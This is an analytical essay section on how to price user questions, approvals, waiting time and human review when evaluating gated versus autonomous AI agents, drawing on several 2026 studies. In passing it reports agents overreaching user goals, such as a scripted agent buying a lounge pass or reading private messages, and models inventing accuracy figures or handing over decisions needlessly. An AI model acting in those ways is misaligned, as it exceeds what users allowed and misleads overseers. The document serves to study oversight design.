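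When a task is worth what it would cost to have the same person do it by hand, the wage cancels out. The price of an answer, as a fraction of the task's value, is then the time to answer divided by the time to do the task. Thirty seconds out of ten minutes is again 0.05. The wage does matter if a more highly paid person answers the questions. An answer from an engineer who earns $120 an hour costs four times as much as one from someone who earns $30.

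Running the calculation backwards shows how much time a published weight implies. The table uses the $30 wage.

| Charge | Reward deducted | Time implied if the task is worth $5 | Time implied if it is worth $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 1.4 units at 0.03 each | 0.042 | 25 seconds | 4.2 minutes |
| UserVille, low effort | 0 | None | None |
| UserVille, medium effort | 0.1 | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
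| UserVille, high effort | 0.5 | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |

Most of these times are believable for a $5 task. Five minutes is reasonable for looking something up in the code, although a minute is rather long for deciding that one doesn't know. For a $50 task, the medium-effort charge implies that a person spends ten minutes before replying "I don't know". The charge of zero for low-effort questions is too low for both tasks, since even an easy answer takes a few seconds.

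The same conversion makes a break-even price easier to judge. If a task is worth $5 and the user earns $30 an hour, Claude Sonnet 4.5's break-even price of 0.38 in the experiment by Pu and colleagues comes to $1.90, or 3.8 minutes of the user's time, per answer. Readers can then judge whether a typical question would take that long to answer.

The time a person needs to return to their own work is often the least certain part of the calculation. If this takes two minutes on top of the 30 seconds spent answering, the price of a single question for the $5 task rises from 0.05 to 0.25. Doubling the wage instead would raise it only to 0.10.

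An experimenter who charges for both messages and questions can base the charge per message on recovery time and the charge per question on answering time. In this example, the charges are 0.20 per message and 0.05 per question.

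## Charging for the wait for a reply

Suppose the customer returning a shirt reads the agent's message two hours after it arrives and takes ten seconds to reply. A price per question or an hourly wage covers the ten seconds of the customer's working time, while the delay cost covers the two hours that the return stays unfinished. The delay cost falls on whoever needs the task finished, who may not be the person answering.

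Real people are often busy with something else when an agent asks a question. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how people tend to switch to other activities while an agent runs. Most simulated humans reply at once, so the charge for waiting is zero, whatever rate the experimenter sets.

### Clocks that stop for the simulated human

An experiment can have a clock and still not count the wait for a reply. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that give advice to a simulated user as they watch it carry out everyday tasks. In the cooking and household tasks, the simulator counts time in ticks of 1.2 seconds. If the assistant takes six seconds to respond, the user carries on for five ticks, and the advice may come too late to prevent a mistake. But the clock doesn't count the time that the model simulating the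 user takes to reply.

Replacing a fixed delay of two ticks with each model's measured delay changed the ranking on the cooking tasks. With the fixed delay, Gemini 4 Argon led, completing 60.9% of tasks in time. With measured delays, it completed 33.1%, and Muse Glimmer, a faster model, led with 42.7%.

Excluding the user model's computing time makes sense because it doesn't indicate how long a person would take to reply. But the experimenter still has to estimate the person's delay, and zero is a poor estimate. When Zheng and colleagues had 45 people play the cooking game, the players replied to 2% of the assistant's messages within ten ticks, while simulated users replied to 79%. Some of the messages gave advice that needed no reply, so the 2% doesn't measure how quickly people answer direct questions.

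A simulated human can also be unavailable. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), the simulated user has scheduled sleep and other periods away, during which messages don't arrive and approval requests get no decision.

### A model with four separate charges

The model by Wang and colleagues divides time into periods, each long enough for an agent to do one unit of work or search existing records once. In each period, the person is available with probability a and can answer one question. The model has four charges:

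- a delay weight, w, for every period in which a task is unfinished
- a search cost, c, for every search
- a notification charge for every question the agent submits
- an answer charge for every question the person answers

The distinction between the last two is important when an agent finds the answer itself and withdraws its question, because the person has received a notification but doesn't have to write a reply.

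The chance that the person first becomes available in period k is (1 − a)^(k − 1) × a, and averaging over k gives a mean wait of 1/a periods. An agent with nothing else to do therefore incurs an average delay charge of w/a. With a delay weight of 0.02:

a = 1: mean wait 1 period, delay charge 0.02  
a = 0.2: mean wait 5 periods, delay charge 0.10

The model charges for one period of waiting even when the person is always available, because the answer arrives at the end of that period. There is no such charge when a simulated human replies instantly.

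While the agent waits, it can search for the answer. If it has no other work and the person is unavailable, another search is worth its cost when

chance of success × (answer charge + w/a) > c

When a search succeeds, the person doesn't have to answer and the agent doesn't have to wait any longer. With a delay weight of 0.02, an answer charge of 0.01 and an availability of 0.2, a search that succeeds half the time is worth 0.055. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, because it raises the chance that the records don't contain the answer.

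### Three ways to spend the wait

An agent that asks a blocking question stops until the person replies, but it can continue after asking a non-blocking one. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) gives a robot one tool that asks the user something and waits, and another that tells the user something without waiting. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents, lets an agent retrieve past records while a confirmation is pending, but any action that needs the user's consent must wait.

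To see how much this matters, take an invented task with three periods of work that don't depend on the missing answer. An autonomous configuration guesses and earns an average reward of 0.60, while a gated one earns 0.72. The person is available in 20% of periods. The delay weight is 0.02, a notification costs 0.03, and an answer and a search cost 0.01 each. There are three gated designs:

- The blocking agent asks, waits for the reply and then does its three periods of work.
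- The working agent asks and does its work while it waits.
- The searching agent does the same, but if it finishes its work without a reply, it searches the records once, in the next period in which the person is unavailable. The search has a 50% chance of finding the answer, in which case the agent withdraws the question.

The blocking agent adds five periods to the task on average. The working agent adds only the part of the wait that remains after it finishes its work. For x periods of work, this remainder averages (1 − a)^x / a periods. With x = 3 and a = 0.2, that is 0.8³ / 0.2 = 2.56 periods. The charges in the table cover only this added time, since every design needs the three periods of work.

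| Design | Added periods | Delay cost | Other charges | Net utility | Break-even delay weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.600 | |
| Blocking | 5.00 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.580 | 0.016 |
| Working | 2.56 | 0.051 | 0.040 | 0.629 | 0.031 |
| Searching | 1.54 | 0.031 | 0.042 | 0.647 | 0.051 |

The blocking agent scores lower than the autonomous configuration, but the other two gated designs score higher. An experimenter who tests only the blocking agent would conclude that asking isn't worth the wait. That is correct for an agent that has to stop, but for one that could have kept working, the blocking test counts nearly twice the actual delay cost. With instant replies and no delay cost, all three gated designs score 0.68, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one over another.

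The autonomous configuration should be allowed to search too. If it searches once before guessing, its average reward rises to 0.66, and subtracting 0.03 for the search and the extra period leaves 0.63. This ties it with the working agent. It also reduces the searching agent's lead from 0.047 to 0.017, so much of that agent's apparent benefit comes from the records rather than the person.

Counting questions can also favor the wrong design. In one example by Wang and colleagues, an agent that can't withdraw a question does best to search first and ask only if the search fails. If it can withdraw the question, it does better to ask at once, which lowers the expected total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. An experiment that charged only for answers would favor the agent that can't withdraw its question.

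### What constant availability hides

Wang and colleagues use the model to test rules for deciding when to ask. Their method, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, finds the best plan for each task alone and for each pair of tasks that share a person. It then uses the extra cost of sharing to decide which agents should ask and which should search. The researchers tested it against three simpler rules on 864 synthetic portfolios, each a set of three or four tasks handled by separate agents that share one person. The policy lowered costs by an average of 18.2% compared with always asking about the most urgent task first, 28.7% with searching once before asking, and 30.6% with asking in random order.

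These averages depend on the mix of portfolios, a third of which have a person who is always available. Always asking cost only 6.3% more than the best possible plan in that third, but 60.1% more where the person was available in a quarter of periods.

The researchers also ran a case study in which GPT-6.1 Sol carried out purchasing tasks. Each agent had to choose the cheapest supplier that met a delivery deadline, but the deadline was missing from its instructions. The agent could look for it in a packet of documents or ask a scripted person. Each portfolio had four tasks, each with two periods of independent work. The delay weight was 1, a notification cost 0.1 and an answer cost 0.5. The agents made no mistakes, so only the timing of searches and questions affected the cost. The table gives the expected cost of each rule, including one in which each agent plans as though it had the person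 to itself.

| Availability | Cost of a search | Pairwise policy | Each agent plans alone | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 12.89 | 12.89 | 13.40 | 20.73 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 13.40 | 13.40 | 13.40 | 26.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 30.68 | 30.97 | 42.65 | 40.25 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 37.25 | 42.65 | 42.65 | 45.85 |

When the person is always available and searching carries a high charge, three of the four rules incur the same total charge of 13.40, because all three ask every question and never search. The person answers one question per period, so the tasks finish in periods 2, 2, 3 and 4, for a delay charge of 11. Four notifications and four answers add the other 2.4.

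The work itself accounts for 8 of that delay charge, and waiting for the person accounts for only 3. When availability falls to 0.25, the charge for waiting under the rule of always asking rises from 3 to an average of 32.25, while the charge for notifications and answers stays at 2.4. An experiment with instant replies would record the same four questions at both availability levels and miss nearly all of the difference in the total charge.

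Simulating instant replies can also lead an experimenter to rank designs wrongly. When the charge for a search is 0.1, always asking has a much lower total charge than searching first if the person is always available, but a slightly higher one if the person is available a quarter of the time. An experimenter who compared these two rules using a simulated human who always replied at once would choose always asking, which is the wrong rule for a busy person.

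However, random waits make the results noisy. The case study ran only ten portfolios in each setting, and with the less available person, the two strategies came out in the opposite of the expected order whether the charge for searching was low or high. With the low charge, always asking averaged 42.1 and searching first averaged 44.5. With the high charge, always asking averaged 46.6 and searching first 45.4. An experimenter who adds random waits therefore needs many more runs, or has to calculate the expected delay as the researchers did.

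The case study doesn't directly compare gated and autonomous configurations. An agent in this model can never act on a guess, so it keeps working until it finds the answer or the person supplies it. To add an autonomous configuration, the experimenter would also need the reward for guessing, as in the invented task.

### One person shared by several agents

When one person oversees several agents, each answer makes the other agents wait longer. Suppose four blocking agents ask at the same time and the person is available in 20% of periods. If the person answers one question per available period, the agents' expected waits are 5, 10, 15 and 20 periods. The average is 12.5 periods, compared with 5 for an agent that has the person to itself. At a delay weight of 0.02, the delay cost per task rises from 0.10 to 0.25. An experiment that gives every agent its own simulated human leaves out this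 increase.

The order of the answers matters when some tasks are more urgent than others. With an availability of 0.5 and two blocked tasks with delay weights of 4 and 1, the person should answer the task with weight 4 first. The other task then waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the person adds 2 to the total cost. Answering in the opposite order would add 8.

Sharing one person among agents also makes searching more valuable, because an agent that finds its own answer leaves the person free for the others. In the case study's last setting, a search has a 24% chance of success and is worth at most 0.24 × (0.5 + 1/0.25) = 1.08 to a single agent, less than its cost of 1.5, so agents that plan alone never search. Under the pairwise policy, agents searched 3.6 times per portfolio and asked 3.0 questions instead of 4, which lowered the expected cost from 42.65 to 37.25. In larger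 simulated portfolios, the policy's average saving over agents that plan alone grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people often answer several questions at once. If the person in the four-agent example answered every question in the first available period, the average wait would again be 5 periods. An experimenter therefore has to decide both how often the simulated human visits and how many questions they answer per visit.

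### Choosing a delay weight

The delay weight should reflect the loss from finishing the task later. The answering person's wage is usually the wrong basis, because someone who leaves a message unread for two hours is doing other things. A wage does apply if someone sits idle until the task is done. Suppose a task is worth $5 and a courier who earns $30 an hour is waiting at the door for the agent to finish. Each minute costs 50 cents, a tenth of the task's value, so the delay weight is 0.1 per minute. If the $5 task is instead a return that loses 50 cents of its value for each day it is late, the weight is 0.1 per day, and a two-hour wait loses about 0.008 of the task's value.

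Deployed systems suggest that many tasks can tolerate a delay. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who build agents between July and October 2025. Of 53 deployed systems, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond, and 17% had no set limit on response time. In separate interviews about 20 systems, only five needed to respond in real time, including voice agents that had to keep up with a conversation. Some of the others processed requests in hourly or overnight batches.

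These figures describe how long the whole system may take, according to its developers. They don't measure how long people take to reply, and a tolerable delay can still do some harm. But they can set an upper limit on the delay weight. In the invented task, asking raises the reward by 0.12 and incurs a charge of 0.04 before any delay, a net gain of 0.08. If users would accept a ten-minute wait for that gain, the delay weight is at most 0.08 / 10 = 0.008 per minute. For a system that runs overnight, a better model charges nothing for delay until the morning deadline and a large amount after it.

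The weight and the availability also depend on the length of a period. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, the median turn by the coding agent Claude Code lasted about 20 seconds. If one period is 20 seconds, an availability of 0.25 gives a mean wait of 80 seconds. A mean wait of half an hour would be 90 periods, which corresponds to an availability of about 0.011, far below any in the 864 portfolios. An experimenter who copies an availability of 0.25 without checking the length of a period could simulate a person who replies unusually quickly.

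### Fixed delays and long tails

Adding the same delay to every reply is simple but ignores how much real waits vary. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines performance fixes that coding agents submitted to software projects. The projects accepted fixes after a median of 1.2 hours, but a quarter of the accepted fixes took more than 16 hours and 6% took over a week. With that median and a constant hourly chance of a decision, only about one fix in 10,000 would still be undecided after 16 hours. A similar long tail is plausible for replies to questions, though these data cover decisions on finished work, and some of the rejections came from an agent's own inactivity rule.

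The wait can also depend on when the agent asks. *BRQGen* (2026) studies requests for more information about bug reports. In the home-automation project Home Assistant, the median reply took 0.52 hours when a maintainer asked within an hour of the report, and 9.76 hours when the maintainer asked after more than four. A second project showed the same pattern, with medians of 1.45 and 13.49 hours. Reporters who never replied also tended to have been asked later. People may still be at their computers soon after filing a report, though the late requests may also have been harder to answer. Either way, if a simulated human is always equally available, an agent can't shorten the wait by asking early.

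A blocking agent's average delay cost depends only on the mean wait, but for an agent with other work to do, it also depends on how the waits vary. The table compares three kinds of wait with the same mean, using the three periods of independent work from the invented task.

| Time until the reply | Mean | Median | Periods added for the working agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 periods | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
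| 20% chance in each period | 5 | 4 | 2.56 |
| 1 period in 90% of cases, 41 in the rest | 5 | 1 | 3.80 |

Independent work can fill a short wait but only a small part of a very long one. If an experimenter used the median of the last distribution as a fixed delay, the agent that works while it waits would lose no time to the delay.

The tail also determines whether the agent should stop waiting. *Nexus*, for example, puts a time limit on each question. With a 20% chance of a reply in every period, an agent that has waited ten periods still expects to wait five more, so if waiting was worthwhile at the start, it still is. Making the blocking agent guess after five periods lowers its net utility from 0.580 to 0.577. With the long-tailed wait, an agent that gets no reply in the first period must wait 40 more. Guessing at that point raises the blocking agent's net utility from 0.580 to 0.649,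 above the autonomous configuration's 0.600.

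## Charging for approvals

Before returning a shirt, the agent can ask the customer which one they mean, or it can propose returning the blue one and wait for a yes. The customer's answer to the first question tells the agent something it didn't know. A yes to the proposal usually adds no information, because the agent would have returned the blue shirt anyway. Asking for approval helps only if the customer says no and prevents a mistake.

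Approvals can also grow with the length of the task, while clarifications are limited by the number of details missing from the request. An agent that needs approval for every step asks for twice as many approvals when the task has twice as many steps.

### Mistakes the score leaves out

If the task score has no penalty for harmful actions, charging for approvals can only lower it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise a scripted agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The user's goals required 11 of them. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those goals.

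Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, but they also refused 5.9% of the required ones. Without approvals, the agent would have carried out all 18 actions. A score based only on required actions would therefore give the autonomous configuration 100% and the one with approvals 94.1%, even before any approval fee.

Some benchmarks penalize harm. AppWorld-UL, for example, fails a task if the agent makes an unexpected change. But this penalizes a trivial purchase as much as a deleted inbox, so an experimenter who wants to judge approvals needs a separate penalty for each kind of harm.

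### What 40 steps cost

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, give a formula for the expected cost of running an agent under human oversight:

total cost = (cost of an autonomous decision × all decisions) + (extra cost of a human decision × decisions sent to a person)

Suppose a task has 40 steps, with one decision each. A decision costs 1 cent if the agent makes it alone and 15 cents if a person makes it, so using a person adds 14 cents. At $30 an hour, 15 cents pays for about 18 seconds of the person's time. The table counts writing the plan as one of the 40 decisions and leaves out the wait for a reply.

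| What the person approves | Approvals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | $0.40 |
| Every step | 40 | $6.00 |
| 10% of steps | 4 | $0.96 |
| One plan, read in 18 seconds | 1 | $0.54 |
| One plan, read in two minutes | 1 | $1.39 |

If the task is worth $5, approving every step costs more than that. Approving one plan is cheaper than approving four steps only if the person reads the plan quickly, so a flat fee per approval would favor plans too much.

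By itself, this formula always favors the fewest approvals because it doesn't count their benefits. Pal and Bhattacharya therefore add a penalty for each mistake the agent makes alone. They tested the approach on a multinational company's purchasing records, using a simulated agent that predicted the next step in each case. The agent sent a step to a person if the situation was rare, had several likely next steps or involved a lot of money.

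The system completed 45.2% of cases correctly with 1.90 human decisions per case, 49.6% with 2.26, and 55.6% with 3.02. The first increase in human decisions breaks even at a charge of about 0.12 of a completed case per decision, and the second at about 0.08. Both break-even charges are probably too high, because the calculation treats every step sent to a person as correct.

### When a review pays

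Whether to review an action depends on four quantities: the chance that it is a mistake (q), the harm if a mistake goes ahead (H), the share of mistakes the reviewer catches (d) and the cost of the review (c). The expected costs are:

No review: q × H  
Review: c + q × (1 − d) × H

Review is cheaper when

q × d × H > c

If an action has a 5% chance of causing $20 of harm and the reviewer catches 80% of mistakes, a review is worth up to 80 cents. If the chance is 0.1%, the review is worth less than 2 cents. This difference supports reviewing only some actions, provided they are chosen well. Reviewing a random 10% of steps covers only about 10% of the expected harm, while reviewing the steps with the highest expected harm (q × H) could cover most of it.

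Reviewers also refuse actions that were fine. If they refuse a share f of good actions and each refusal loses L, the condition becomes

q × d × H > c + (1 − q) × f × L

### How long approvals take and what they catch

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured both the time and the mistakes. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction set by the user. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt. The last column shows how much harm a mistake must cause for a review to be worth its cost, assuming that 5% of requests are mistakes, the reviewer's time is worth $30 an hour and wrong refusals cost nothing.

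| What the prompt shows | Median time | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 16.3 s | 45.0% | 8.3% | $6.04 |
| Exact details of the action | 23.4 s | 56.7% | 10.0% | $6.88 |
| Details, restrictions and a full log | 38.6 s | 67.5% | 12.5% | $9.53 |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 33.2 s | 75.8% | 14.2% | $7.30 |

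The short prompt becomes worthwhile at the lowest level of harm, but once a mistake costs more than about $9, the prompt that states the consequence is the better choice, even though it takes 17 seconds longer. If each wrong refusal costs $1, the break-even harm for the short prompt rises from $6.04 to $9.56.

These break-even figures are rough because they use medians, which probably understate the average time, and because reviewers may be less alert when 5% of requests are unsafe instead of half. The advantage of stating the consequence over showing the log is also uncertain. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with an interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more.

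In Yan's study, people who decided on all 18 actions took 142.1 seconds, or 7.9 seconds each. Another group decided on only the 10 actions that a model had flagged and took 120.0 seconds, or 12 seconds each. Approvals fell by 44% but time fell by only 16%, probably because the model had already let the easy actions through. A fixed charge per approval would therefore have overstated the time saved.

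An approval should therefore cost about as much as a 30-second answer if the person has to read a log, and perhaps a quarter of that if they glance at one line. The fee and the reviewer's accuracy should come from the same kind of prompt. With the short prompt, charging for a hurried 16-second review while simulating a person who catches every mistake would overstate the harm prevented by a factor of 2.2.

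The reviewer's assumed accuracy can determine the outcome. *READY or Not* (2026), which calculates how much human review a system needs to reach a reliability target, tested several reviewer success rates. Lowering the rate from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points. At 80%, 311 of the 496 policies tested sent every case to a person.

A reviewer's accuracy can also fall as the number of approvals grows. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who turned prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session.

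In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this decline for 125 coding-agent actions. In one version, the reviewer was perfect for the first 25 reviews, then lost 2 percentage points of accuracy with each one after that, down to a minimum of 20%. Sending 64% of the actions to this reviewer let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending all of them let 57% through. That result depends on the rate of decline, which Turan assumed rather than measured in people. An experimenter could measure it by planting incorrect proposals among the real ones and blocking them before they take effect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this test for deployed systems.

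### Harm that grows with autonomy

The condition for review treats each action separately, but one unnoticed mistake can lead to others. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, include this in a model of delegation:

cost per action = c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + β × a)

Here, a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of a review, and h is the expected harm of an unreviewed action before mistakes spread. The number β sets how quickly harm grows with the unreviewed share. The model assumes that a review prevents all the harm.

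If β is zero, the model reduces to the earlier condition with a perfect reviewer, so the person should review everything when h exceeds c and nothing when it doesn't. If β is above zero, the cheapest share can lie in between:

a = (c − h) / (2 × β × h)

The formula applies when the result is between 0 and 1. A negative result means reviewing everything, and a result above 1 means reviewing nothing. The table compares the formula with the optima the book reports for β = 1.5.

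| Harm as a share of review cost | Best unreviewed share, from the formula | Reported in the book |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | – |
| 0.30 | 0.78 | – |
| One third | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Above 1 | 0 | 0 |

The reported 0.78 fits a ratio of 0.30, not one third. Correcting this raises the number of reviews in a 40-step task from about 9 to 13 but changes the expected cost by less than 1%. The book also says full autonomy isn't worthwhile when harm is below the review cost, but under its own formula full autonomy has the lowest expected cost whenever that ratio is 0.25 or less.

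Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has estimated these parameters, so an experimenter can't use the optima to decide how many steps to review. The model does give a reason to test partial review as well as the two extremes. At a ratio of one third, the loss per action, measured in reviews, is 0.78 when a third of actions are reviewed, 0.83 when none are, and 1.00 when all are. The model treats all actions as equally risky, so it leaves out the gain from choosing which ones to review.

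### The confidence at which to hand over

An agent can apply the same condition using its own confidence. If p is its probability of being right, the chance of a mistake is 1 − p. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, assume that the person is always right, so the agent should hand over the decision when

p < 1 − c / H

If a mistake carries twice the penalty of a review, the threshold is 50%. At four times the penalty it is 75%, and at 50 times it is 98%. Turan's simulation penalizes letting the worst actions through 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, which helps explain why the policy with the lowest total penalty, before fatigue, was to send almost everything to a person.

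An imperfect reviewer lowers the threshold to 1 − c / (d × H). If H is four times c and the reviewer catches 45% of mistakes (d = 0.45), as with the short prompt, the agent should hand over only when its confidence is below 44%.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on predictions such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. The prompt gave each model a simple rule and stated how often that rule was right. After predicting, the model chose whether to act on its prediction or hand over the decision.

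With no costs stated, the models differed widely in how readily they handed over decisions. The researchers estimated the rule's accuracy at which each model would hand over half its decisions: 53% for GPT-5-mini, 91% for GPT-5-nano and above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B, which would hand over most decisions even if the rule were always right. The same approval fee would therefore lead to very different total charges across models.

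The researchers then told two models that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for handing over. The table shows how often the models made the choice with the lower penalty.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning, no costs stated | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| More reasoning and costs stated | 78.8% | 87.1% |

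Stating the costs worked best when the model could also reason. Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the calculation raised its score to at least 98% on every dataset, including one it hadn't trained on. But the model learned from these examples to take the accuracy from the prompt. When the prompt didn't include that figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84% overall and to between 48% and 68% at a cost ratio of four.

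Agents in real tasks are seldom told how accurate they are, and their own estimates are unreliable. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and type of case. An experimenter who compares selective approval with full autonomy should therefore check how often the agent hands over the right decisions, because a poor threshold can look like evidence against approvals.

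### Grouping approvals

Approving several steps together reduces interruptions, but a person who approves a plan before the agent starts can't catch mistakes in carrying it out. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people use web agents. The most common error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it performed. In one case the agent listed "click July 4th" but the screen showed July 9th.

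A reviewer who approves single steps can also miss a problem that depends on an earlier step. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what is in the file.

Zhou and colleagues also compared checkpoints during a task with a single check at the end, using 48 people and tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Their method chooses checkpoints based on the total expected time to confirm the work, find the first error and redo the steps from there. Checkpoints cut the average time from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. Each check was 38% shorter because it covered fewer steps.

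Checkpoints reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, which favors frequent checks. The agent's work took 78% of the total time, and with checkpoints participants spent more time confirming but less time looking for errors. A charge for the person's attention alone could therefore show a much smaller saving, or none. Because the checks came after the steps they covered, they could limit rework but not prevent an irreversible action.

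Some plan approvals also clarify the request. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), a study of spreadsheet agents, has a separate category for requirements that users mention after seeing a plan. If a simulated human replies to a plan with "yes, but refund it to my card", the experimenter should charge for the clarification as well as the approval. An experiment that limits replies to yes or no would miss this benefit of showing users a plan.

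## Testing whether the ranking depends on the price

After deciding which contacts to charge for, an experimenter has to set a price for each, and those prices can determine which configuration wins. In an invented example, the autonomous configuration completes 60% of its tasks. The gated configuration completes 78%, but the user answers three questions and gives five approvals per task. If a completed task is worth $50 and each contact costs $2, the extra 18 percentage points of success are worth $9 per task.

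| What the experimenter charges for | Calculation | Gated configuration's lead per task |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 9 − 3 × 2 | $3 |
| Questions and approvals | 9 − 8 × 2 | −$7 |
| The same, plus $50 for each failed task | 18 − 8 × 2 | $2 |
| The same, plus $1 of delay for each contact | 18 − 8 × 3 | −$6 |

The winner changes with every row, although the agents do the same thing in all four. The rows differ only in what the experimenter charges for, so running more tasks wouldn't show which row is right. The experimenter can still show how far the result depends on the charges, starting with the analyses that need the fewest assumptions.

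### Reward and contacts before net utility

The first step is to report the success rates and the number of each kind of contact before combining them. Without these figures, readers can't recalculate the gated configuration's $7 deficit using other prices. A reader who knows the success rate is 78%, with three questions and five approvals, can decide that an approval takes a quarter as long as an answer and charge $0.50 for it. The contacts then cost $8.50, and the gated configuration leads by $0.50 even without a charge for failures.

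In the test of clarifying questions by Ta and colleagues, the model K2-Think V2 has a fairly high success rate but a strongly negative final score, because it took many turns, produced many tokens and incurred large penalties. Someone who cares about the user's time but not about tokens would need separate figures for turns, tokens and penalties to judge whether the model deserves that score.

### How certain is the break-even price?

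In the example, the break-even price is $3 per question for the first row and $1.13, $2.25 and $1.25 per contact for the other three. These prices are more useful than the leads because they don't depend on the $2 price, though they still depend on the estimated success rates.

Suppose each configuration ran on its own set of 200 tasks. The standard error of the difference in success is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 200) = 0.045

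The 95% interval for the gain then runs from about 9 to 27 points. At a failure cost of $50, each point of success is worth $1, so the interval for the break-even price runs from $1.14 to $3.36. The assumed price of $2 is well inside that interval, so 200 tasks are too few to establish which configuration is better at that price. Narrowing the interval enough to exclude $2 would take about 4,000 tasks per configuration if the estimated gain stayed at 18 points.

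This calculation treats the number of contacts as exactly eight. In a real experiment the number varies between tasks, and a bootstrap accounts for this variation as well. The experimenter draws tasks at random from the results, with replacement, to make a new sample of the same size, recalculates the break-even price, and repeats this thousands of times (10,000 in Zhang and colleagues' case). Zhang and colleagues keep all the runs of a task together, because three attempts at the same task provide less information than one attempt at each of three tasks. If both configurations ran on the same tasks, the experimenter should also keep their results paired, which usually narrows the interval.

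A break-even price is a ratio, so it is unstable when its denominator is close to zero. If two gated designs differ by only 0.05 contacts per task, a small chance difference can multiply their break-even price or change its sign. Health economists have the same problem with cost per year of life gained. *Handling Uncertainty in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* describes their usual solution, which is to fix the price and calculate an interval for the net benefit instead. In the example with failure costs, the lead at $2 per contact is $2, with an interval from −$6.90 to $10.90.

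### Sweeping the price

The experimenter then repeats that comparison over a range of prices and, at each price, computes the share of bootstrap samples in which the gated configuration ranks higher. The table shows these shares for the example with the $50 failure cost and no delay cost, estimated with a normal approximation instead of resampling.

| Price per contact | Average lead | Samples in which the gated configuration wins |
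|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $10 | 99% |
| $1.50 | $6 | 91% |
| $2.00 | $2 | 67% |
| $2.50 | −$2 | 33% |
| $3.00 | −$6 | 9% |

A user whose time costs less than $1.50 per contact can choose the gated configuration with some confidence, and one whose time costs more than $3 can reject it. Between those prices, it is unclear whether the gated configuration is the better choice.

Health economists plot these shares as a cost-effectiveness acceptability curve. Fenwick, Marshall and colleagues explain the method in *Using and interpreting cost-effectiveness acceptability curves* (2006), using a trial of 4,060 patients with an irregular heartbeat. One group took drugs to control their heart rate and the other to restore a normal rhythm. Rate control saved $5,077 per patient and added 0.08 years of life, a gain too small to be statistically significant. Yet when the researchers resampled the data 10,000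 times, rate control was the better choice in 99.94% of samples with a year of life valued at $50,000, and in 99.42% at $100,000.

The same can happen with agents. If the success rates were 70% without human contact and 72% with it, the difference wouldn't be significant over 200 tasks. But eight contacts at $2 each would still make the autonomous configuration the clear choice, which an experimenter who compared only success rates would miss.

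Experimenters should fix the range of prices before they see the results, basing it on something like measured answering times and wages. Otherwise they can pick a range in which their preferred design always wins.

### Changing price and delay together

Changing one charge at a time can make a result look more robust than it is. The next table therefore shows the gated configuration's lead when price and delay cost change together, again with a failure cost of $50.

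| Price per contact | No delay cost | $0.50 per contact | $1 per contact | $2 per contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $14 | $10 | $6 | −$2 |
| $1.00 | $10 | $6 | $2 | −$6 |
| $1.50 | $6 | $2 | −$2 | −$10 |
| $2.00 | $2 | −$2 | −$6 | −$14 |

An experimenter might start from a price of $1 and a delay cost of $0.50, where the gated configuration leads by $6. Raising the price to $1.50 cuts the lead to $2, and so does raising the delay cost to $1. From either test alone, the experimenter might conclude that the gated configuration wins regardless, but raising both charges puts it $2 behind. The two charges could easily rise together, since a busy person's time is expensive and their replies tend to be late.

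In this example every contact delays the task, so only the sum of the two charges matters, and the configurations tie when the sum is $2.25. This no longer holds if only some contacts delay the task. If the agent could keep working while it waited for answers but had to stop for the five approvals, the last row of the opening table would have a delay charge of $5 instead of $8, and the gated configuration would trail by $3.

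### What a failure costs

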